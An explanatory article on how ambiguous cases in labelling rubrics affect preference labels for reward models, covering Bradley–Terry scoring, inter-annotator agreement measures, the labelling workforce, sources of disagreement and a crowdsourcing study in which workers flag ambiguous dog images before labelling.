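# Finding Ambiguous Cases Before Labelling: What Crowd Studies Show for Reward-Model Rubrics

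## Preference labels, reward models and the instructions labellers follow

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to an AI system's responses to prompts. Developers use the scores to train a second model, usually a chatbot, to produce responses that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the scores are based on people's judgements. Paid labellers read two responses to the same prompt and record which is better, and each record is called a preference label. The labellers follow written instructions, but no instructions cover everything. A pair is an ambiguous case when even a careful and knowledgeable reader cannot tell from the instructions which response to prefer.

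Researchers who study crowdsourcing, the practice of splitting work into small paid tasks for many people online, have tried asking workers to look for ambiguous cases before labelling begins (advance flagging). The task owner, the person or team that writes the instructions and decides what counts as a correct label, then rules on each case and adds the ruling to the instructions. The original studies used simple items and anonymous workers, whereas reward models require judgements about pairs of long responses, increasingly made by paid professionals.

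### From one comparison to a score

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Response A gives a number of days and a line on storage. Response B says it depends and lists five factors. A labeller picks A, which produces one training record containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating such records as ground truth, since people make them under instructions, under time pressure and sometimes in ambiguous cases.

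To turn these records into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, call the de facto standard for learning from pairwise preferences. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a labeller choosing A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

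If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.5, the gap is 1 and the probability is about 0.73, so labellers should choose A roughly 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the gap or the probability, so a raw score has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons held back from training, and by its calibration and downstream effects.

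Training uses the same formula to infer scores from recorded choices. The reward model is a neural network that outputs one number per response. For each record, the developers compute a penalty, −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), and they adjust the network to reduce the average penalty. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the score gap has a size of one minus the probability the model gave to the recorded choice, which is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. Fitted to this pair alone, the scores settle at a gap of about 1 when labellers split 73 to 27. The gap is the same whether the 27 saw some merit in B or read an unclear instruction differently. How much such labels harm the finished reward model is a separate question.

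OpenAI's InstructGPT project, an early and much-copied use of the method, collected labels faster by having people rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 36 for nine responses (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so a labeller who misjudges one response because of a gap in the instructions can get all eight wrong.

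*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model: preferences are transitive, a single score determines them, only the difference in scores matters, and labellers have no individual effects. These assumptions often fail in practice. The last one matters most here because, if one labeller takes "helpful" to mean thorough and another takes it to mean brief, the model treats their labels as if they came from one slightly inconsistent person.

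A bare choice also leaves out how strong the preference is, so many projects ask for that too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons and picked the same side 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first chosen "much better" and 58.6% where they had chosen "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but it suggests that labellers can disagree with each other for the same reason that they change their own answers.

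### Two kinds of rubric

The labelling rubric tells labellers how to judge responses. It sets out the criteria and their order of priority, gives some worked examples, and explains what to do about ties. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) published an unusually complete rubric along with NVIDIA's dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Labellers first check whether they should skip the task, for instance because the prompt contains personal data or asks for medical advice. They then rate each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness before comparing the two.

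Labellers should compare responses on overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. Length and complexity normally count only when the responses are otherwise equal. Labellers may call one response "much better" if the helpfulness ratings differ by at least two points. In a worked example about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, a response that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong beats one that names England with the right date and city, because the user asked for the winner. (The published example mistakenly has "Response 1" in place of "Response 2".) Labellers who see a tie should slightly prefer the shorter response, and they can mark both as invalid if both are very bad.

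Even rules this detailed can be ambiguous. In OpenAI's rubric for its final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness for most tasks. The more helpful output still won if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task did not seem to be in a "high stakes domain". The rubric's examples of such domains were loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice. Two conscientious labellers could disagree about whether a question on bottling vegetables at home is high stakes, since a mistake can cause food poisoning, and only the task owner can say which of them is right.

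The correct label can also change with the owner's purpose. The instructions for labelling InstructGPT's training data put helpfulness first, while those for the final evaluations reversed the priorities, so the correct label for the same pair of responses could differ between the two tasks. The team also revised its instructions during the project when they proved confusing or inconsistent. Flagging ambiguous cases in advance is an attempt to make some of those revisions before anyone labels data under the old wording.

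A grading rubric is something else, although recent papers often call it simply a "rubric". Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define it as a set of criteria for a given prompt. A scorer, often a language model, checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of the results:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

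For the rice question, the criteria might be "gives a time limit in days" with weight 3, "says how to store the rice" with weight 2 and "stays under 100 words" with weight 1. A response that meets the first and third earns 4 points out of 6. One set of 402 prompts in *Autorubric* (2026) has an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria per prompt. Experts curated these criteria, and a model scores them. A labelling rubric, by contrast, covers every prompt in a project and is written for human readers. Both kinds of rubric can be ambiguous, but the remedy discussed here is for the labelling rubric.

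### How to measure agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. In the InstructGPT project, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test, reached 77.3%. These figures are hard to interpret on their own, because two people choosing at random between the two responses in each pair would agree about half the time.

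Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula as (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction bites hardest when one label dominates. In this invented example, two labellers check 100 responses for an unwarranted refusal:

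| | Labeller 2: no | Labeller 2: yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labeller 1: no** | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| **Labeller 1: yes** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two labellers agree on 80 of the 100 responses, so Pₒ is 0.80. By chance they would both answer "no" with probability 0.85 × 0.85 and both "yes" with probability 0.15 × 0.15, which makes Pₑ 0.745. Kappa is then 0.055 / 0.255, or about 0.22. It is low because, of the 25 responses in which at least one labeller saw a refusal, they agreed on only five. If each labeller had used "yes" and "no" equally often, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

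In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models acting as judges had 84.3% raw agreement on whether answers were faithful to their sources, but their chance-corrected agreement was lower for faithfulness than for the other qualities they judged. Some statisticians regard such results as a flaw in kappa and prefer measures that are less affected by lopsided labels. Reporting raw agreement, chance-corrected agreement and label frequencies together avoids most of the problem.

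Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above, it also comes to 0.22. It works with any number of labellers and with missing labels, and it can treat "slightly better" against "much better" as a smaller disagreement than a reversal. For numerical ratings, such as helpfulness from 1 to 5, researchers can use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. It has one version for a single rating and another for the average of several, and they are easy to mix up. If half the variation in single ratings reflects the items, the single-rating figure is 0.50, but the figure for the average of three labellers is 0.75, even though the individual ratings are no more reliable.

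Filtering can also raise agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where the weighting penalises large disagreements more. They had collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. The kappa was therefore measured on the cleaned dataset, and little can be inferred from it about how often labellers agreed at the outset. The team took a wide split as a sign that the task was too subjective or that labellers had missed something. A gap in the rubric would produce the same split, and the filter would remove the pairs that showed it.

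None of these statistics measures accuracy to intent, which is how often labels match what the task owner meant. If the rubric doesn't cover length and every labeller favours longer answers, agreement will be perfect but the labels may still be wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and each of them can be entirely consistent. Measuring accuracy to intent requires answers from the owner. When OpenAI screened labellers, it compared candidates' rankings with its researchers' own and used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff.

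### Who the labellers are

For many years the typical labeller in crowdsourcing research was an anonymous worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where tasks usually paid a few cents, according to FlowingData. Workers picked a task and read the instructions on the page. Amazon closed the platform permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the companies that now recruit people to train models. It also cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to do their tasks, which is a problem for any method that depends on people noticing what instructions leave out.

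OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, screened them with a test, trained them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 labellers in 77 countries and regions. Two outside vendors recruited and managed them, and required a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering work experience for code. Labellers sent questions and complaints to the vendors' support staff.

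Licensed professionals are at the top of the market. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate in advertisements for attorneys, but it is far from typical. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each per day. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

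Higher pay does not guarantee closer contact with the task owner. 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. After an AI system interviewed her for Mercor, she joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria that were in effect grading rubrics. Managers referred only to "the client" and never told her whose model it was. The project stopped after two days. Her next one, rating chatbot conversations, began with a video briefing scheduled 45 minutes after the contract. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among the grievances of US data workers.

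The choice of labeller changes the labels. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. On the 2,885 comparisons where the members of each group agreed among themselves, the two groups still gave different labels 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Expertise evidently does not remove disagreement, but without a record of the intended answers, we cannot tell which group was closer to them or how many disagreements a clearer rubric would have settled.

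Advance flagging requires labellers who can spot gaps in the instructions and an owner of the instructions who will rule on them. Anonymous crowd workers may not know enough to spot the gaps, and a lawyer hired through an intermediary may have the knowledge but no way to reach the owner. Contractors who share a chat room may already get many of the rulings they need. The question is therefore whether advance flagging improves preference labels on pairs of model responses, and for which of these groups. Improvement could mean higher agreement between labellers, labels that better match the intent behind the instructions, or a better reward model, and a gain in one does not establish a gain in the others. Some preferences also remain ill-defined even under a structured labelling protocol, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) notes, so rulings cannot resolve every case.

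## How ambiguity differs from difficulty, carelessness and difference of opinion

When two labellers disagree about a pair of responses, a ruling from the task owner is only sometimes the right fix. One labeller may have skimmed, or may not know the subject. Both may know too little about the user. The instructions may leave the case open, or the labellers may want different things from a chatbot. Rulings take up the owner's time and make the instructions longer, so flagging cases in advance works best if labellers can tell ambiguous cases from the rest.

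### Five sources of disagreement

The rice question can produce all five. One labeller might prefer Response A, which gives a number of days and a line about storage, while another prefers Response B, which gives five factors.

| Source | Test | With the rice question |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | More care settles it | A labeller missed the line on storage |
| Difficulty | More knowledge settles it | Neither labeller knows whether that number of days is safe, but a food scientist does |
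| Missing context | More information about the user settles it | The user may be cooking for someone with a weak immune system |
| Ambiguity | Only a ruling settles it | The instructions contain nothing on whether a direct answer beats a fuller one |
| Taste or values | A ruling settles it only by choosing a side | One labeller likes short answers and the other likes thorough ones |

It makes sense to try the tests from the top, since a second look costs far less than a ruling.

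*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) distinguishes difficult items, which a good enough expert can handle, from ambiguous ones, for which "it would be unclear even to an expert what to do". It describes ambiguity as an interaction between the item and the instructions, so no item is ambiguous by itself. A photograph of a toy dog is ambiguous if the question is only whether the image contains a dog, and clear once the task owner adds that toys count. Likewise, two responses that differ only in length are ambiguous under a rubric with no rule on length, but easy to judge under the HelpSteer3-Preference rubric, which favours the shorter response in a tie.

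Nobody can therefore count the ambiguous cases in a dataset without seeing the instructions, and hiring better labellers will not remove them. A majority vote will not remove them either because, as Pradhan and colleagues point out, it finds the most common interpretation, which may not be the one the owner wanted.

Ambiguity is harder to separate from taste, because both call for a ruling. After the ruling, a labeller who had misjudged the owner's wishes understands them and has no complaint, while a labeller with different tastes follows the rule but still thinks the other response is better. A project could tell the two apart in advance by asking each labeller which response the owner wants and which one they prefer themselves. The instructions are probably unclear if labellers disagree about what the owner wants, but they are working as intended if labellers disagree only about what they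 like.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, drew up a similar list from 132 publications and ten interviews with people who had worked on labelling projects. Their five sources are error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and identity. Impossibility means that the item lacks necessary information, such as context. Identity covers labels from the wrong kind of labeller, such as AI-generated answers in a study of human preferences. The list has no separate category for difficulty.

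They also recommend two tests. Letting labellers mark an item as impossible to label separates missing context from ambiguity. Having the same person label an item twice is meant to separate ambiguity from subjectivity, but it seems unlikely to do so, because a labeller who has misunderstood the owner can be just as consistent as one whose tastes differ from the owner's. Repeat labelling is better at catching careless mistakes, but few researchers use it. Harvey and colleagues cite a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-processing research report it.

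Slips may also matter less than expected. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read while giving preference labels, found no link between reading less of a response and disagreeing with other labellers. Re-reading was associated with agreement, and long, looping paths through the text with disagreement. Labellers who keep going back and forth may well be stuck on something the instructions don't cover.

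Workers can lose pay when ambiguity is mistaken for error. Harvey and colleagues describe research on managers who treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of people. Widespread disagreement more likely means that the items are ambiguous or lack information, and withholding pay does not fix either problem.

Papers also use these terms differently. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) uses "ambiguity" for cases that need more context. Its workflow measures ambiguity and disagreement separately, then adds context to the ambiguous items and sends the disputed ones to a group discussion, which produces new guidelines.

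### Three pairs of responses

Examples in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) show how the tests work on real pairs. In one, a user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server", naming a widely used database program. In one response, the chatbot describes itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it displays the program's command prompt and asks what to do next. A second look changes nothing, and more knowledge helps only a little, since some labellers may not recognise the command prompt. The user could settle the matter by saying whether they wanted a description or a simulation, so the main problem is missing context.

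But the labeller usually can't ask, and still has to choose. If the rubric has no rule for prompts with two reasonable readings, the pair is ambiguous as well. The owner could rule that a simulation beats a description whenever a user asks the chatbot to pretend. That would settle the label without revealing what this user meant.

Another user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Expertise in jewellery won't help labellers choose between them. The pair is ambiguous if the rubric has no rule on length. Even if the rubric uses length to break ties, labellers could disagree about whether the extra detail makes the longer response more helpful. Once the rubric's owner settles that too, any remaining disagreement is a matter of taste.

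The third user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response is a refusal. In the other, the chatbot accepts the idea and starts with the politics, sociology and psychology involved. The user has already explained that this is for a game, so the open question is the owner's policy on political violence in fiction. The owner could settle that with a ruling, but would also be taking a side, because some labellers will think such games harmless and others will not. Labellers who disagree may mind being overruled on this, though few would mind losing an argument about the length of an answer on necklaces.

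### What labellers disagreed about in two large datasets

Zhang and colleagues took their examples from two datasets released in 2024. In MultiPref, four labellers compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, chose one and recorded whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five labellers scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated the difference between a labeller's two scores as a preference. They counted a pair as diverging if labellers disagreed about which response was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference.

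By this definition, about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some labellers significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figures include pairs that its creators dropped from the public version because of high disagreement, whereas the 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference excludes such pairs.

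To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, and a pair could have several causes. The last column below is a rough match to the five sources of disagreement and is not part of their analysis.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
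| Two readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% | Missing context |
| Length | 38% | 44% | Ambiguity or taste |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Ambiguity or taste |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Missing context |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Ambiguity or values |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% | Ambiguity |
| Answer against refusal | 5% | 4% | Ambiguity or values |
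| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% | Ambiguity or values |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Slip or difficulty |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from labellers' mistakes. The table is better evidence that most disagreements aren't mistakes than that they come from preferences. Its categories describe how the responses differ, but ambiguity also depends on the instructions. A disagreement about length could come from a missing rule, from a labeller who ignored the rule, or from a rule that left the choice to labellers. The 38% is therefore not an estimate of how many disagreements a ruling on length would prevent. The causes were also hard to classify. The researchers' agreement with each other had a kappa of just under 0.6.

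The scores from reward models trained on these labels gave little indication of which pairs people had disagreed about. The researchers tested whether a small gap between two scores could identify pairs with strong disagreement, using a measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels reached 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Models that predict a spread of scores for each response did somewhat better, reaching at most 0.615 and 0.648. A language model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs in MultiPref, almost the same as the 73.1% for pairs on which people agreed. Developers who want to treat ambiguous cases differently would do better to find them before training than to rely on the trained model's scores.

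### Two good answers, or no preference at all

Some prompts have more than one good answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also took in Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, dates from 1963, so both years are reasonable answers. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as language, religion and work. Three people saw each prompt with three responses. They marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a reason, rather than picking a winner. In 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the three responses. Participants accepted more than one response in 70.1% of their 321 judgements.

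The 79% is close to what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure mostly shows that people found the responses good enough. Someone who accepts two responses may still prefer one of them.

The written reasons are better evidence of different viewpoints. On the use of Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a practical answer about corporate life, and two of them also accepted an answer explaining the tension between national identity and business norms. Labellers who had to choose between these answers might pick different ones, and the dataset would then record a disagreement where there was hardly any. Letting labellers mark a tie would help more than a ruling on the role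 of Malay.

Other labels don't reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, for cases where someone had scored an identical exchange more than once. They found 44 in which the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged 25 of these (57%) to be "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real opinion. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14 cases, they thought the person had formed a preference on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

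These cases were all inconsistent to begin with, so 57% is not the share of all preference labels that have no opinion behind them. Still, unstable labels don't necessarily cancel out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, less consistent people gave lower ratings, and leaving them out reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Items such as replies to "Hello" aren't worth a ruling from the owner. It takes less work to drop them or let labellers record that they have no preference.

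### Which disagreements discussion can settle

Another way to find out why people disagree is to let them talk. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 Mechanical Turk workers for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, without a formal definition of sarcasm. In the other, they used written definitions to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

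Workers first labelled items alone. The researchers then put them in groups of three, with one dissenter for each disputed item, and gave them two rounds of text chat. Each worker then chose their own final label or "irresolvable", and ticked reasons for the disagreement. Some workers dropped out, leaving 308 usable groups. The researchers considered a disagreement resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label.

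Groups were less likely to resolve a disagreement when more of their members called the case subjective, or blamed a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of resolving a case were almost 90% lower when all members called it subjective than when none did, and about three-quarters lower when all blamed a fuzzy definition. This fits the idea that discussion can't give workers a definition that only the owner can supply. However, workers gave their reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. Written definitions weren't enough to make agreement more likely, since groups in the sarcasm task resolved their disagreements at least as readily as groups that had such definitions.

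The results on accuracy are more useful for telling the sources apart. The researchers had correct answers for 25 of the sentences about people and places. Discussion made individual workers more accurate. In two smaller comparison groups, of 24 and 26 workers, accuracy did not improve when workers looked at the items again or saw how others had labelled them, so most of the mistakes were probably not slips. Groups that agreed were more likely to settle on the wrong label if members thought the case needed expertise, which suggests that discussion does little to make up for a lack of knowledge.

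Before the discussion, workers also predicted whether others would agree with them, which takes a skill similar to flagging ambiguous cases in advance. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to agreed and disputed items, was 61% for the sentences (chance is 50%) and no better than chance for sarcasm. When they predicted disagreement, they were usually right, but they missed many disputed items.

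### One view or many

Whether a difference of taste is a problem depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between prescriptive labelling, in which everyone applies one view set out in the instructions, and descriptive labelling, in which labellers give their own views. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. If the owner doesn't choose between them, the labels will mix the two and serve neither purpose well.

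They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with three groups of 20 people. The first group said whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. Their raw agreement was 73.9%, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.20. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether the posts met the criteria for hate speech, and had 93.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and had 72.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.15, no better than the group giving personal opinions.

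People evidently fall back on their own views when a policy has gaps, so an ambiguous rubric can produce disagreements that look like differences of taste. But the experiment measured only agreement, not whether the labels matched the policy's intended meaning.

Flagging ambiguous cases in advance assumes that the labelling is prescriptive. If the owner wants each labeller's own preference, two people who choose different responses have both done the job correctly, and ruling on which choice is right would spoil the data. Under prescriptive labelling, Röttger and colleagues call disagreement a "call to action", because someone has misapplied the instructions or the instructions are inadequate.

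An obvious objection to rulings is that they erase legitimate differences of opinion. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one view can disregard minority beliefs, especially if marginalised people have no part in the choice. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that labellers may be extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence about facts or public opinion, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. If they are representatives, training them on worked examples and overruling them when they deviate takes away the independence that gives their judgements authority, and adding rulings to the instructions does much the same.

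A defender of rulings can reply that vague instructions leave the decision to whoever the company happened to hire, not to the public, and that the reward model then averages those people's views into one score. Outsiders can at least challenge a written ruling, if the owner publishes it. Many developers also never meant to consult the public. Coyne quotes the InstructGPT researchers, who wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and argues that this approach keeps responsibility with the developers. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers instead mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, although they also discussed hard cases with them on Slack.

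The reply is convincing for length and format, where a company is entitled to choose its own style. It is much weaker for political and moral questions, where a published ruling is still one company's opinion. Coyne recommends that designers decide on style, knowledgeable labellers judge facts, a sample of the community judge offensiveness, and a representative group decide on political controversies. An owner could sort flagged cases this way, ruling on the necklace answer and leaving the video game case to a wider group.

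## Asking crowd workers to find ambiguous cases before labelling

An owner can rule only on cases that somebody has noticed, and owners tend to miss gaps in their own instructions because they already know what they meant. Pradhan and colleagues therefore asked crowd workers to find the ambiguous cases. They tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk with questions about pictures of dogs, and published the final version of the study in 2022.

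The find-resolve-label method is a compromise between two older ones. In a typical Mechanical Turk project, the owner posted instructions, collected several labels per item and combined them afterwards, with little idea of what had confused people. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, instead has trusted labellers try out the instructions on a sample, agree on how to handle the hard cases, update the instructions and start again. This makes the instructions clearer but takes a lot of open-ended discussion. Find-resolve-label also updates the instructions, but without that discussion.

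### The three stages

In the Find stage, each worker sees the owner's question, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", and a request for ambiguous examples. The worker searches Google Images, uploads a picture for which the right answer seems unclear, and gives it a short "concept tag" such as "toy dog". Writing the tag makes the worker justify the choice. It also shows the owner why the worker found the picture ambiguous, since a picture of a stone dog half hidden by a hedge could be unclear because the dog is a statue or because it is partly hidden.

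Workers in the pilots found the request hard to understand, so the owner also has to supply one ambiguous picture as an example. Even then, some workers sent more pictures of the same kind. Others sent pictures that were ambiguous in general, like the results of a search for "ambiguous image", but unrelated to the question about dogs. The researchers admit their own instructions were ambiguous, and reworded them to ask for pictures that differed from the example and fitted the question.

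In the Resolve stage, the owner looks through the pictures, clicks on the ones worth deciding and marks each as a yes or a no. The owner doesn't have to write anything. Software then adds the chosen pictures, their tags or both to the instructions, first the yes cases ("you should select concepts like these") and then the no cases.

New workers use these instructions in the Label stage. The owner can have them label a sample first and, if the labels are poor, go back for another round of finding ambiguous cases and ruling on them.

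### What the workers found

During the pilots, one worker sent a picture of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog". The researchers had thought of toy dogs only as playthings. When they tried to work out what the worker meant, they learned that the term also means a small breed. Another worker sent a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the reality television star Dog the Bounty Hunter.

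The Chihuahua example is the best argument for asking other people to look for ambiguous cases. The researchers didn't know the second meaning existed, so rereading the instructions would probably not have revealed it. The bounty hunter example is less useful because few image collections need a rule for that case, but it shows how easily a task owner in a hurry could dismiss a real ambiguity.

The researchers then compared two ways of searching, using the plain question about dogs. Fifteen workers each looked for one example after seeing only the model picture. Another 15 also saw every example submitted earlier in their group, including mistakes and duplicates. The researchers judged whether each example was correct (a plausible ambiguity for this question), unique (different from the others) and useful (likely to confuse real labellers). A hot dog is correct and unique but not useful,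 because hardly anyone would hesitate over it.

| | Workers on their own | Workers who saw earlier finds |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) |
| **Unique** | 27% (4 of 15) | 40% (6 of 15) |
| **Useful** | 27% (4 of 15) | 33% (5 of 15) |

The rise in useful examples amounts to one picture. The rise in correct examples is larger, which makes sense because workers in the pilots struggled to grasp the task, and more examples should help with that. But the second group was a single chain in which each worker saw what came before, so one good early find could have influenced everyone who followed, and another chain might have turned out differently.

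Either way, most submissions were of no use to the owner. This is a minor problem with pictures, which the owner can dismiss at a glance, but it would be a bigger one if each submission took several minutes to read.

### Six tasks about dogs

To find out whether the rulings improved labels, the researchers needed to know the intended answers. They wrote three questions and gave each two possible intents, making six tasks. All six used the same 40 pictures, which the researchers had sorted into 11 categories, from ordinary dogs to aeroplanes.

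| Task | Question | What the owner wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Is there a dog in this image? | Dogs, including small breeds |
| 1b | Is there a dog in this image? | Dogs, small breeds, and similar animals such as wolves and foxes |
| 2a | Is there a fake dog in this image? | Animals that people often confuse with dogs |
| 2b | Is there a fake dog in this image? | Cartoons, stuffed toys, robots, statues and dog-like objects |
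| 3a | Is there a toy dog in this image? | Small breeds |
| 3b | Is there a toy dog in this image? | Stuffed toys and robots |

The researchers imagined a reason for most of these. The owner in task 1b, for example, is training a model to avoid animals and thinks pictures of wolves and foxes will help.

They then compared five versions of the instructions. One had no examples, one had random examples, and the other three had rulings on ambiguous cases, shown as pictures, as tags or as both. Nine workers judged each picture under each version, and no worker took part in more than one condition. The table gives accuracy to intent, as a percentage of labels.

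| Instructions | 1a | 1b | 2a | 2b | 3a | 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 75.6 | 70.1 | 47.8 | 78.7 | 69.1 | 92.9 |
| Random examples | 83.0 | 66.4 | 59.0 | 85.5 | 78.7 | 96.0 |
| Ambiguous cases, pictures only | 88.0 | 89.5 | 68.5 | 85.8 | 89.2 | 93.5 |
| Ambiguous cases, tags only | 91.0 | 91.0 | 79.0 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 96.9 |
| Ambiguous cases, pictures and tags | 91.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 86.4 | 88.3 | 96.6 |
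| **Gain from tags over random examples** | **8.0** | **24.6** | **20.0** | **1.5** | **12.3** | **0.9** |

Workers who saw tags were more accurate than those who saw random examples on every task, but the gain ranged from 0.9 to 24.6 points. The top row, which shows how well workers could guess the owner's intent without help, helps to explain this range. They guessed worst on tasks 2a, 3a and 1b, which had the three largest gains. On task 3b, nearly everyone already assumed that a toy dog was a plaything, so there was little left to correct.

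Some of this pattern is inevitable, since accuracy of 96% can't rise by 20 points. But tags also removed a larger share of the remaining errors where the intent was surprising. Compared with random examples, they eliminated 73% of errors on task 1b, 58% on 3a and about half on 2a and 1a, but 23% on 3b and only about 10% on 2b.

The paper lists task 2a as the more intuitive reading of "fake dog" when describing the method, but calls it one of the less intuitive tasks when discussing the results. The workers' answers support the second description. Without examples, they were right 47.8% of the time on task 2a and 78.7% on task 2b, so most people evidently take a fake dog to be a statue or a toy, not a fox. If the first description is right, tasks 2a and 2b are exceptions to the pattern. It seems more likely that the researchers misjudged what workers would find natural, which is the mistake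 that flagging ambiguous cases in advance is supposed to catch.

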